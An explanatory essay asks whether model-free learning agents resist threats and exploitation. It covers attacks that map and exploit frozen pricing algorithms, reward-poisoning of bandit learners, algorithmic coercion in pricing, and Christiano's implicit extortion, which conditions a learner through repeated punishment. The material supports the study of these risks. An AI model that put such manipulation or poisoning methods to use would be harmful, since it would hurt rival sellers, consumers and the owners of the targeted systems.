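# Can Other Agents Exploit a Model-Free Agent, and Does Avoiding Planning Protect It?

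## What model-free agents are and what it means to exploit them

A model-free agent is a decision-maker, usually a computer program, that learns from rewards which actions to take, without using a model of the world to predict what each action would lead to. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Many of these programs interact with others that have their own interests, such as rival sellers or opponents in a board game. Their lack of foresight might protect them, because a threat relies on the target predicting what will happen if it refuses, and a model-free agent makes no such prediction. Whether it does depends on what "exploit" means and on which features of an agent an opponent can take advantage of.

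An online seller, for example, can let a program set its prices using only the prices on the market and its own profit. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, found that such programs, when competing with one another, consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023), in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, tested three published pricing programs, including the one from Calvano and colleagues, against an attacker. They trained each program against a similar one, froze what it had learned, and placed it in a simulated market with the attacker as the only other seller. The attacker started with no knowledge of the program's strategy. It varied its own price, recorded how the program responded to each pair of prices, and used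 these responses to find the repeating cycle of prices that earned the attacker the most on average.

The mapping took at most 1,753 market periods. With prices from 0 to 1 and no production costs, the attacker then earned 0.363 per period against Calvano's program, which earned 0.229. When both sellers ran the same algorithm, they had earned 0.233 and 0.278. The other two programs competed in markets where the cheaper seller takes every customer. They earned nothing, while the attacker earned 0.600 against one and 0.243 against the other.

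Only the attacker looked ahead in this experiment. The programs had also stopped learning by the time the attacker arrived, and a seller might hope that a program that keeps learning would do better. *Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) studies a program that updates after every round against a rival that knows the update rule, the payoffs and everyone's past moves. The update rule determines what such a rival can do.

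### How a model-free agent chooses

Q-learning, the method behind all of these pricing programs, keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. In the simplest, "stateless" version, which Arslantas and colleagues used, the program revises only the estimate for the action it has just taken:

new q = old q + α × (payoff − old q)

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the latest payoff. Suppose a program can charge a high or a low price, its estimates are 0.50 for high and 0.40 for low, and α is 0.1. It charges the high price, the rival undercuts it, and it earns nothing. The new estimate for the high price is 0.50 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.50) = 0.45, and the estimate for the low price stays at 0.40. If the same thing happens twice more, the estimate for the high price falls to 0.405 and then to 0.3645, which is below the estimate for the low price.

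The program needs some randomness in its choices, or it would never detect that a neglected action has become worthwhile. One common rule, ε-greedy, takes the action with the highest estimate except in a small share of rounds, when it picks at random. Arslantas and colleagues used the softmax rule, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(q/τ). The smaller τ is, the more often the program takes the action with the highest estimate. With τ at 0.1, the three undercuts above lower the chance of a high price from 73 to 41 percent.

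The program starts from known estimates and updates them by a known rule, so a rival that sees every action can keep an exact copy of them. The rival cannot predict the next random draw, but it knows the odds and how each of its own moves would change them. Arslantas and colleagues therefore treat the estimates as the state of a system that the rival influences, and use dynamic programming to compute the rival's best long-run strategy. Their rival knows far more than a real competitor would; they chose it as a benchmark for judging less well-informed rivals.

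Full Q-learning attaches an estimate to each pair of a state and an action. In pricing studies the state is usually the last period's prices. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, give the update as

new q(s, a) = old q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max q(s′, ·) − old q(s, a)]

where r is the reward, s′ is the state that follows, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that sets the weight of later rewards. The term with the maximum can look like foresight. But the program only reads it off its own table, for a state that it has already reached, and simulates nothing. Seeing past prices does widen what the program can do. As *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out, it gives Q-learning a way to retaliate when a competitor departs from a high price.

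The rival's strategy appears in neither formula. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) says one reason to use Q-learning is that a seller cannot solve for the right values directly, since its profit depends on a price that someone else sets. The program treats the rival as part of the environment, and Grondin and colleagues note that this approach generally assumes that the other agents' policies are fixed. A rival who is steering the program violates that assumption on purpose.

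Policy-gradient methods, the other large family of model-free learning methods, directly adjust the policy, which is the rule that gives each action its probability in each situation. After a period of play, they raise the probability of actions that preceded better-than-usual reward and lower the probability of the rest. A rival affects such a learner in the same way as before, by influencing which actions lead to reward.

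An agent that searches a model, by contrast, runs the model forward under several candidate actions before it moves, compares where they lead and picks the best. This planning is often a tree search that samples many continuations. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, contrast it with model-free choice, which they describe as looking up an action. In the example above, a searching program with a correct model of the rival could compute that the high price would earn nothing before charging it once, whereas the Q-learner changed its ranking only after three bad rounds.

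### Planning, learning, modelling others and being predictable

A model-free agent does not plan when it chooses. Model-free agents can still differ in whether they keep learning during the interaction, whether they represent other agents as having their own policies, and whether those agents can predict them. The table classifies several agents by all four properties.

| Agent | Plans when it chooses | Learns during play | Models opponents | Predictable to others |
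|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning program, still learning | No | Yes | No | Its odds, to a rival that knows the rule and sees all play |
| The same program, frozen | No | No | No | Yes, once a rival has observed its replies |
| Informed rival in Arslantas and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | To anyone who can solve the same planning problem |
| Go network without search | No | No | No | To anyone with a copy |
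| The same network with search | Yes | No | Only as players like itself | Largely, to anyone with a copy |
| Sequence model with frozen weights | Not explicitly | Yes, through its input | Unclear | Its odds, to anyone with a copy and the history |

Whoever deploys a program can often decide whether it learns during play. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), a pricing experiment, used only the strategy that Q-learning had converged to in simulation, because the method learns too slowly for a real market. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) instead bases its theory on firms that never stop revising their strategies. Between these two approaches, Rocher and colleagues let their programs retrain after an attack, which was a partial remedy at best. Retraining restored much of the lost profit in some of the markets, but when attack and retraining alternated over ten episodes, profits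 tended to fall for both sellers.

An agent can be predictable without learning or planning anything. In 2011, two sellers' pricing rules drove the price of a book about flies to $23,698,655.93 on Amazon. One of the rules multiplied the other seller's price by 1.270589. Rocher and colleagues suggest that an attacker could have pushed that rule's price up to the most that customers would pay and kept it there. A planner can be just as predictable to an opponent that has a copy of its model and knows its goal.

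The Go network is hard to classify because it learns from planning but can play without it. During training, programs such as KataGo, a strong open-source Go player, use a tree search to examine positions and adjust the network toward the moves the search preferred. A user can then switch the search off and let the network choose moves in a single pass, as a model-free agent does. Hester and Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, describe a similar arrangement in model-based learning, where planning over a learned model updates the value function. An argument that relies on the agent not forecasting when it chooses therefore applies to the Go network, but one that relies on the agent having trained without look-ahead does not. Because the network's weights don't change during a match, an opponent can also study them at length, as researchers did when they trained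 opponents to beat KataGo.

A sequence model is a network that produces the next item in a sequence from everything that came before it. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. Because the input includes the record of earlier rounds, the model's behaviour can adapt while its weights stay frozen, so an opponent is in effect playing against a learner.

The model differs only in degree from a fixed policy that reacts to recent moves. A frozen Q-table also gives different replies to different histories, but its memory is short. In the two-seller market that Grondin and colleagues take from Calvano's work, with 15 possible prices and one period of memory, the table distinguishes 225 situations, and an attacker can visit every one it can reach. With two periods of memory, there are 50,625. As memory grows, mapping the replies one by one soon becomes hopeless, so the opponent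 has to work out how the model adapts.

### Games, equilibria and commitment

A payoff matrix lists what each player earns for every combination of actions. Here two sellers each choose a high or a low price, and the row seller's profit comes first.

| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Low** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the action that earns a player the most, given what the other does. Low is the row seller's best response to both High (4 against 3) and Low (1 against 0), and the same holds for the column seller. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. The only one in this game is Low against Low. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both sellers would prefer that they both choose High. It is also general-sum, meaning the two payoffs do not add up to a constant. Learners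 do not always end up at the equilibrium. When Grondin and colleagues had two simple Q-learners play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the pair learned to cooperate, though with heavy losses along the way.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, each player shows a coin, and the row player wins if the coins match.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
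| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The minimax value of such a game is the most a player can guarantee on average, whatever the opponent does. A row player who shows heads half the time averages 0 against any opponent, and no other strategy guarantees as much, so the value is 0. If the row player shows heads 70 percent of the time, an opponent who always shows tails wins 70 percent of the rounds and loses 30 percent, for an average gain of 0.4 per round, which is the policy's exploitability.

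The Stackelberg value is the best payoff a player can get by committing to a strategy first, when the other player best-responds to it.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at once, Up is better for the row player in either column, so the column player chooses Left and each earns 1. If the row player can commit to Down, the column player does best with Right, and the row player earns 2. The row player can do better still by committing to a mixture. If it chooses Up slightly less than half the time, the column player still prefers Right, and the row player's average approaches ½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5, which is the Stackelberg value. The column player earns 1 under the commitment to Down but only about 0.5 under the mixture.

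Hartline (2026) shows in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that a leader facing a learner can play its Stackelberg strategy in every round instead of announcing its commitment. The learner's environment then stays the same, so any algorithm whose regret (its average shortfall against the best single action in hindsight) vanishes will settle on the best response.

### Three kinds of harm and their baselines

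A fixed policy can lose to an opponent that has worked out a best response to it. In a zero-sum game such as matching pennies, the baseline for this loss is the minimax value. General-sum games have no agreed baseline, and the choice can greatly change the measured loss. One program that Rocher and colleagues attacked, designed by Tesauro and Kephart, earned 0.002 when both sellers used it and nothing under attack, while the other seller's profit rose from 0.003 to 0.600. Measured against its earlier profit, the program lost only 0.002. But when the attacker aimed to raise both profits together, each seller earned 0.300, and compared with that outcome the program lost 0.300. In another variant, the attacker kept the program's profit within 0.04 of its earlier level and still earned 0.600, so an owner who watches only the program's own profit could miss the attack.

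Manipulation requires a target that is still learning. The opponent chooses moves for their effect on the learner's later behaviour, and may give up some payoff now to get that effect. Hartline counts an algorithm as manipulable if, in some game, an opponent can earn more than its Stackelberg value by a margin that does not vanish as the rounds go on. Whether an opponent can do this depends on whether the algorithm keeps ordinary regret or the stricter swap regret small. This definition measures the opponent's gain, which need not match the learner's loss. In the last matrix, a learner held at the Stackelberg outcome earns about half its equilibrium payoff, but Hartline's definition does not count this as manipulation. In other games, the learner may even benefit from being steered, if the two sides' interests are close enough.

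Extortion means harming the target whenever it refuses to comply, with or without a stated threat. Suppose a target earns 10 if nobody interferes, 7 if it pays an extorter 3, and 4 if it refuses and is harmed. Inflicting the harm lowers the extorter's own payoff by 1. The baseline is the 10 that the target would have earned against an opponent that did not tie harm to refusal, so a target that pays loses 3. This loss does not show up in the other two measures, because paying is the target's best response to the extorter's rule, and the extorter earns no more than its Stackelberg value of 3, the most it could get by committing to any rule.

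It is harder to set a baseline for extortion when the harmful act is also ordinary conduct. A seller that answers a price cut with a price cut may be punishing its rival or merely competing. In the study by Calvano and colleagues, pricing programs kept prices high by punishing a price cut for a time and then gradually returning to cooperation. A program that learns to keep its price up because of such punishment earns more than it would at the competitive equilibrium, but less than it would if it could undercut without reprisal. Whether its rival is extorting it depends on which of these two outcomes is taken as the market's normal state.

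## The argument that an agent which does not plan cannot be threatened

Extortion seems to need a target that can look ahead. A shopkeeper pays a racketeer because he expects a broken window if he refuses, and a shopkeeper who expected nothing would keep his money. This suggests an argument that model-free agents are immune to threats:

1. A threat changes what its target does only if the target forecasts what refusal will bring.
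2. A model-free agent makes no such forecast.
3. An opponent who knows this gains nothing by threatening the agent, and so does not threaten it.

If all of this holds, nobody threatens the agent, and because it lacks foresight, it does better than a more sophisticated agent would in its place.

### Support from Schelling

The best support for the argument comes from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote about bargaining and nuclear deterrence during the Cold War. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he treats deterrence as persuading an enemy that avoiding certain actions is in its own interest. Whether a threat works therefore depends partly on how well the enemy reasons, and Schelling observes that threats often fail to control madmen and small children.

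Schelling returned to the subject in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. In its first chapter, "The Diplomacy of Violence", he distinguishes brute force, which succeeds when it is used, from the power to hurt, which succeeds best when held in reserve. Victims yield because of damage they believe is still to come, so this power cannot make a target yield if the target has no beliefs about the future.

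The next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, comes close to stating the whole argument. Schelling recalls the dispute of the early 1950s between the Iranian prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. British and American diplomats warned Mossadegh that his stubbornness would damage his country, and apparently could not tell whether he understood them. Schelling compares their task to threatening a new puppy with a beating if it wets the floor. He concludes that a threat cannot work on someone who cannot hear it, cannot understand it or cannot control himself, and that the other side will probably not even make it.

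People sometimes make themselves hard to reach on purpose. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, an online review of the 1960 book, quotes a passage about firms that hire a collecting agency to recover debts. The agency passes the firm's demands to the debtors, but the firm is no longer available to hear their pleas or threats, though it can still reason about the future as well as before. A model-free agent is more like the puppy, which may hear the warning and still not connect it with anything that will happen later.

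### Chicken with and without a target that responds

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or drive straight. Clifton's (2020) research agenda on conflict between AI systems, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, gives these payoffs, with the row driver's first.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
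| **Straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other. If the row driver thinks the other will drive straight with probability p, swerving is worth −p and driving straight is worth 1 − 11p. The two are equal at p = 0.1, so she should drive straight only if p is below 0.1.

Suppose the column driver throws his steering wheel out of the window while the other driver watches. She can forecast that she will lose 10 if she drives straight and 1 if she swerves, so she swerves and he gains 1. He wins because he gave up the option to swerve. As Schelling put it, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

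The outcome changes if we replace the row driver with a program that always drives straight and cannot observe the other car. If the column driver throws out his wheel, both crash and he loses 10. If he knows he is facing the program, he keeps the wheel and swerves, losing only 1, and the program earns 1. The row driver, who could respond, earned −1 against the same opponent.

One of Schelling's examples works the same way. Gandhi could stop trains by having his followers lie down on the tracks, because at some point only the train's driver could prevent bloodshed. The tactic works only if the driver sees the people and foresees what will happen. Protesters who knew that a train had no driver or sensor would have no reason to lie down in front of it.

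However, being unable to respond helps an agent only if its fixed action is the right one. If a program always swerves, the other driver can drive straight and earn 1 without committing to anything. Model-free learning can produce either program. If the drivers that a program met in training drove straight more than 10 percent of the time, swerving earned more on average, so the program probably learned to swerve.

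### Commitment races

If committing first wins a game of Chicken, both drivers have a reason to hurry. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this as a trap for agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. Such agents want to commit as soon as possible, but committing too soon can be disastrous. In Chicken, both drivers could throw out their steering wheels before either has looked at the other, and then crash.

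A driver may have good reason to take this risk. Suppose she expects that if she pauses to look, the other driver will commit first, so that pausing is worth −1. If she commits without looking, she earns 1 if the other driver is still watching and −10 if he is committing too. If c is the probability that he is committing, then committing without looking is worth 1 − 11c, which is better than −1 as long as c is below 2/11, or about 18 percent. Two drivers who both put the probability at 10 percent will therefore both commit and crash.

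The race also gives agents a reason to avoid learning about each other. A driver who sees the other throw out his steering wheel has to yield. Clifton points out that if she cannot see his car, and he knows it, he has less reason to throw out the wheel. But Clifton also notes that a country that monitors another closely may detect an attempt to build a doomsday device. Watching a rival can therefore help if it reveals a commitment in time to prevent it, but hurt if the rival can no longer undo the commitment.

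*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence, proposed that an agent could resist this pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and made the narrower claim that if the two sides' commitments overlap a little, the scheme can keep the overlap from escalating into disaster. If both agents commit before simulating each other, they are in much the same position as the two drivers who commit blind.

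A model-free agent has no reason of its own to join the race, since it does not anticipate other agents' commitments or work out what it would gain by making one. Its owner can still join on its behalf. Clifton expects that the people overseeing AI systems may also want to commit early, and a firm does this when it deploys a program with fixed behaviour and lets its rivals find out.

### Does a model-free agent make no forecasts?

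An agent that only looks up stored values makes no forecasts, but it can still give in to an announced threat if the announcement is part of its input. Suppose a firm trains a pricing program among rivals that sometimes threaten a price war, and that always start one if the program then undercuts them. These price wars will lower the program's stored value for undercutting after a threat, so it will keep its price up the next time a rival makes one. An unfamiliar kind of threat would have no such effect, so the agent is partly immune at best.

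Neural networks raise a further difficulty, because people often call a network model-free based on how they trained it, which does not settle how it chooses actions. Training strengthens whatever internal computation leads to more reward, and in some tasks that computation may be a form of looking ahead. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that the line between model-free and model-based methods is blurring.

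Most of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto targets. A careless push can make a level unsolvable, so thinking ahead helps. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used model-free reinforcement learning to train a network that had no model of the game and no search procedure. The network was recurrent, meaning it carried information forward from one step to the next, and it repeated its internal computation three times before each move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99 percent of the test levels. In the same tests, a network with a built-in component that simulated future moves solved 84 percent.

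Guez and colleagues also tested whether the network would perform better with extra computation time. They made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, which gave the network more computation but no new information. Performance on levels of medium difficulty improved by about 5 percent, while a simpler recurrent network showed no such improvement. They deliberately defined planning by behaviour, so their results did not show whether the network was planning internally or had learned very good rules of thumb.

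Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network of the same design. They say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. To look for plans, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one kind of probe predicted whether the player would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. The predicted pushes usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the network started with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

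A probe can find information in a network that the network never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the plans and checked whether the player's behaviour changed too. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the network's internal activity to represent the long route as the plan. When they altered the player's planned path in the last of the three layers, the player took the long route in 98.8 percent of cases, compared with 27.8 percent for random alterations of similar size. When they altered the planned path of a box, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 percent. They also found that the plans grew more accurate when the player had to stand still, which would explain why extra time helped in the earlier experiments.

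Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found similar plans in their own copy of the network. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. The player sometimes walked in circles before making an irreversible move, and the plan changed 60 percent faster during these circles than at other times. The extra steps may have given the network more time to plan.

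But Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching for one. Searching would mean generating several plans, predicting how well each would turn out, and picking the best. They found no sign that the network assigned values to competing plans, and concluded with low confidence that it does not search. Their alterations also had weaker effects than those of Bush and colleagues, who had used simple handmade levels. On difficult levels, altering a box's planned direction had the intended effect 49.3 percent of the time, and altering the player's planned direction did so 7.1 percent of the time.

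*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later traced part of the mechanism, which the network had learned from reward alone. The paper found connections in the network that encode how each action changes a position, which amounts to part of a model of the game. These connections extend a plan forward from a box and backward from a target. When a plan runs into an obstacle, a negative signal spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another route can form.

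A network may therefore make forecasts even if its training was model-free. None of these experiments tested whether such a network would respond to a threat. Sokoban has no opponents, and predicting where a box will go is much easier than predicting what a rival will do after its demand is refused. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in Mini PacMan, a game in which ghosts chase the player, but they say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

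Language models are probably the clearest exception to the claim that agents with model-free training make no forecasts. Bush and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, which corrects itself partway through its written reasoning. Such a model can read a threat and write out what would happen if it refused before it answers.

### Opponents who threaten anyway

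Even if an agent makes no forecasts and always drives straight in Chicken, its safety depends on what its opponents know. Suppose a driver meets a series of opponents and cannot tell what kind each one is. A share b of them respond to what she does, and the rest are programs that always drive straight. If she commits to driving straight by throwing out her wheel, she gets 1 against a responsive opponent and −10 against a program, for an average of 11b − 10. If she plans to swerve, she gets −1 against both, since a responsive opponent who expects her to swerve will drive straight. Committing is therefore better for her when b is above 9/11, or about 82 percent. The programs are safe only if they make up more than about 18 percent of opponents, because when they are rarer, drivers commit against everyone and crash into them.

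An opponent may also find out too late that its target does not understand the threat. In a 1959 meeting that Schelling recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American politician Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Schelling advises governments that want their threats believed to get into a position where they cannot fail to react as they said they would. Such a commitment makes a threat more convincing to a target that understands it, but it also prevents the threatener from sparing a target that turns out not to understand.

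An extorter can also benefit from harming an agent that will never give in if others are watching. In the earlier example of extortion, the extorter lost 1 by inflicting harm and gained 3 from a target that gave in. The extorter gains nothing from the unyielding agent itself, but if harming it persuades even one onlooker to give in, the extorter comes out 2 ahead. Schelling notes that people often communicate their power to hurt by using it, and an agent that cannot give in may be a convenient target for such a demonstration.

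An opponent that cannot get what it wants by threats may use force. After Britain and the United States failed to persuade Mossadegh to give way, they helped overthrow him in 1953.

### The cost of not responding

When an agent is protected from threats, it is because it does not respond to its opponent, and an agent can plan without responding. A planner that commits first, or that cannot see the other car, does as well in Chicken as the program that always drives straight. A program with the single rule "swerve if the other driver has no steering wheel" does no planning, yet it loses to every driver who commits.

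An agent that cannot connect its own actions to what the other side will do in response will ignore threats, but it will also miss out on offers, because both depend on that connection. Schelling points out that a threat of destruction may work only if it comes with an implicit promise not to destroy the target if it complies.

In the Stag Hunt, another game in Clifton's agenda, being unable to respond can leave an agent worse off. Two hunters earn 3 each if both hunt a stag and 1 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter earns 0 and the other earns 2. When one hunter visibly commits to the stag, a partner who can respond joins in and earns 3. If the partner is a program that always hunts hares, a hunter who knows this will hunt hares too, and both earn 1. The program earns 2 less than a responsive partner would, the same amount that the program in Chicken gained by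 being unable to respond.

A program that always hunted the stag would avoid this loss, but its designer would have to know in advance which game it would play. A program with a fixed action also cannot profit from some offers. Suppose someone will pay 3 for a favour that costs the agent 1. If the agent always does the favour, nobody needs to pay for it, and if it never does, it earns nothing.

An agent that does respond can discourage excessive demands without giving up fair deals. Suppose two parties are dividing 10, and both get nothing if the second rejects what the first proposes. The second party thinks an even split is fair. If the first demands 6, the second can accept with probability slightly below 5/6, so that the first averages slightly less than 5. A proposer who knows this policy does better by asking for 5. The policy works only on proposers who anticipate it, and two parties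 with different ideas of a fair share will sometimes both end up with nothing.

The argument for immunity also covers only announced threats, because those are the ones that work solely through the target's forecasts. Even if an agent made no forecasts and every opponent knew it, an opponent may still be able to teach a model-free agent to comply by harming it each time it refuses. Schelling's puppy can learn from punishment in this way, although it cannot understand a warning about the floor.

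## Extortion through reward and punishment alone

In *Implicit extortion* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes how someone could extort a learning program without threatening it. A manipulator wants a target to do something, such as pay money or leak information, and can take a destructive action that hurts them both. The manipulator takes this action every time the target fails to comply. A target that learns from reward comes to comply because refusing has led to lower reward. It doesn't need to represent a threat, or even to know that the manipulator exists.

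In Christiano's bluntest example, a manipulator asks the target for $100 every day and launches a cyberattack on any day the target doesn't pay. A person would recognise this as extortion at once, but a reinforcement learning program might learn only that paying leads to better results.

### When extortion pays

Once the target has learned to pay, it refuses only when it explores. Christiano supposes that this happens 10 percent of the time, which he considers high for important decisions. Each punishment costs the manipulator $500 and the target $150. Over ten demands, the manipulator collects nine payments of $100 and punishes once, for a net gain of $400. The target loses $1,050, so together they lose $650.

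To put this generally, let ε be the share of demands that the target refuses, g the manipulator's gain from each payment, and c its cost for each punishment. The manipulator makes a profit if

(1 − ε) × g > ε × c

In the example, this is $90 against $50, a profit of $40 per demand. Extortion stays profitable as long as the target refuses fewer than one demand in six. The manipulator must also make refusing worse for the target than paying, so the expected harm from a refusal, h, must be greater than the cost of a payment, p. Otherwise the target will learn to refuse, and the manipulator will keep paying for punishments that achieve nothing.

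Christiano gives a simpler rule of thumb. He defines payment efficiency as g/p, the manipulator's gain for each dollar the target pays, and destructive efficiency as h/c, the harm done for each dollar spent on punishing. Extortion is profitable when the product of the two exceeds ε. In the example, the product is 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, so the rule suggests that the manipulator would profit even if the target refused nearly 30 percent of demands. Under the exact condition, the manipulator would already lose money at 17 percent.

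About half of the gap closes if the manipulator punishes no more than it has to. A $150 punishment is more than it takes to make a target pay $100. If the manipulator punished at random, slightly more than two refusals in three, the expected harm would still exceed $100, and the average cost of a refusal would fall from $500 to about $333. The exact condition for such a manipulator is

(g/p) × (h/c) > ε / (1 − ε)

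which allows refusals up to 23 percent in the example. The rule of thumb has ε on the right-hand side instead, because it ignores the payments that the manipulator loses when the target refuses. This matters little when refusals are rare: with ε at 1 percent, the exact threshold is 0.0101 instead of 0.01.

Christiano thinks payment efficiency is often about 1 in practice and destructive efficiency above 1, which would make extortion possible whatever the value of ε. He offers no data for this. If the product of the two efficiencies is exactly 1, extortion is profitable only when the target refuses fewer than half of the demands, but any target that has really learned to pay will refuse less often than that.

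### Teaching the target to pay

The manipulator has to punish the target many times before it learns to pay. For example, a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 might start by valuing paying at −100 and refusing at 0. Each punished refusal moves its estimate for refusing a tenth of the way toward −150. The estimate doesn't drop below −100 until the eleventh refusal, and by then the manipulator has spent $5,500. At $40 per demand, it needs 138 more demands to earn that back.

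Christiano suggests that the manipulator start with rewards instead. It could send the target $20 every time the target sends $10. Once the target has learned that sending money is profitable, the manipulator reduces its payment toward $10, leaving the target a small profit. When the target pays consistently, the manipulator starts punishing refusals and gradually withdraws the reward. The target's choice depends only on the difference between the payoffs of the two actions, and that difference is the same whether it gains $10 instead of nothing or loses $10 instead of $20.

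This method doesn't reduce the number of punishments for the Q-learner above, because the learner's estimate for refusing still has to fall from 0 to below −100 and changes only when it refuses. But a target that already pays refuses only one demand in ten, so the manipulator collects about nine payments between punishments. If the manipulator always charged as much as the target's current estimates allowed, it would take in nearly $5,600 while carrying out the eleven punishments, and would roughly break even over the whole transition.

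*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) analyzes a closely related problem mathematically. The target is a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses among the same few options and learns which gives the most reward. An attacker can alter each reward before the program receives it, and wants the program to choose one particular option nearly always. The attacker also tries to keep the total size of its alterations small.

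If the attacker makes the desired option look better, it has to intervene in almost every round, so the total intervention grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If it makes the other options look worse, it has to act only when the program chooses one of them. Many bandit algorithms explore less over time, and against these the total intervention grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. For example, a program that chooses another option with probability 1/t in round t will do so about seven times in the first 1,000 rounds and only about twice in the next 9,000. A manipulator therefore has good reason to move from rewards to punishments, since it will rarely have to act once the program has settled down.

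Jun and colleagues also prove that a punishment of fixed size works only if it exceeds the largest advantage that any other option has over the desired one. This matches the requirement that harm exceed the payment. Their attacker has an easier task than Christiano's manipulator because it tampers with the reward signal directly and doesn't have to hurt anyone.

A manipulator may also be unable to do enough harm to control the program. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers programs that move through a series of states and receive rewards between a fixed minimum and maximum. In some environments of this kind, an attacker that can alter rewards only when the program disobeys cannot induce the behaviour it wants. This could happen if a single refusal took the program to a state where it earned more than it had lost through the punishment.

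### A leader that commits to a response

Punishing a refusal costs the manipulator $500 and does not recover the $100, so a manipulator that considered only the current demand would not punish. The manipulator in the example profits because it follows a fixed rule, which makes it a Stackelberg leader that has committed to a way of responding instead of a single action. The target's best reply to the rule is to pay any demand below $150, so the manipulator could have asked for almost $150. Like the leaders in Hartline's analysis, it can let the target learn the rule through play without announcing it.

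An agent can achieve far more by committing to how it will respond to others than by committing to an action. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, model two sellers of similar products. The first uses software that reacts instantly to the other's price and that its owner rarely reprograms. The second can change its price only once per period and cares only about that period's profit. In their numerical example, both sellers charge 1.00 and earn 0.75 under ordinary competition. If the first seller can commit only to a price, it charges 1.14, the second charges 1.05, and the first earns 0.76.

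If the first seller can commit to a rule for reacting, it charges 1.93 as long as the second charges 2.15. It responds to any other price with whatever price is most profitable for itself, so it cuts its price sharply if the second seller goes slightly below 2.15. The second seller's best alternative is to charge 1.14, which earns it no more than complying does. If it complies, the first seller makes 1.21, more than the 1.00 that each would make if they colluded perfectly. The second makes 0.76, slightly more than under ordinary competition, so customers bear the cost. Whether this counts as extortion of the second seller depends on whether its profit is compared with what it would make under competition or under perfect collusion.

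This second seller understands the rule it faces. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) points out that an algorithm is itself an explicit commitment, so deploying one might count as communicating any threat it contains. But Brown and MacKay also study a seller that sees only its own prices and profits, and moves its price in whichever direction has been raising its profit. Against this learner, the first seller uses a smoother rule and charges about 92 percent of the learner's price. Because the first seller now cuts its price when the learner does, higher prices earn the learner more, and it settles at 1.73. In a simulation with slightly slower software, the learner took about 20 periods to reach its final price.

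The learner ends up with a lower price than the informed seller, but the two faced different rules, so this doesn't show that ignorance protected the learner. Under the first rule, profit peaks at a price of 1.14, except for an isolated higher profit at exactly 2.15. A learner that moved in small steps would probably stop near 1.14 and miss the exception. A manipulator therefore has to design its punishments around how its target learns. These results come from a model. MacKay said in WTOP's *What’s ‘algorithmic coercion,’ and why is it making things we buy more expensive?* (2026) that the research did not explore which companies use the practice.

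### Would planning help?

Christiano argues that a model-based learner would be just as vulnerable. It would learn a model in which refusing causes an attack, then use that model to plan and decide to pay. He attributes the problem to the way both kinds of agent learn what tends to follow from their actions, without understanding why, and act on it. He thinks an agent that refused to do this would be at a serious disadvantage, because there is much it couldn't learn any other way. An organisation that drops a practice because it has always worked out badly may be vulnerable for the same reason.

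A planner could be easier to extort. The Q-learner above needed eleven punishments before it began to pay. A planner that added the first attack to its model might pay the next day, which would save the manipulator $5,000.

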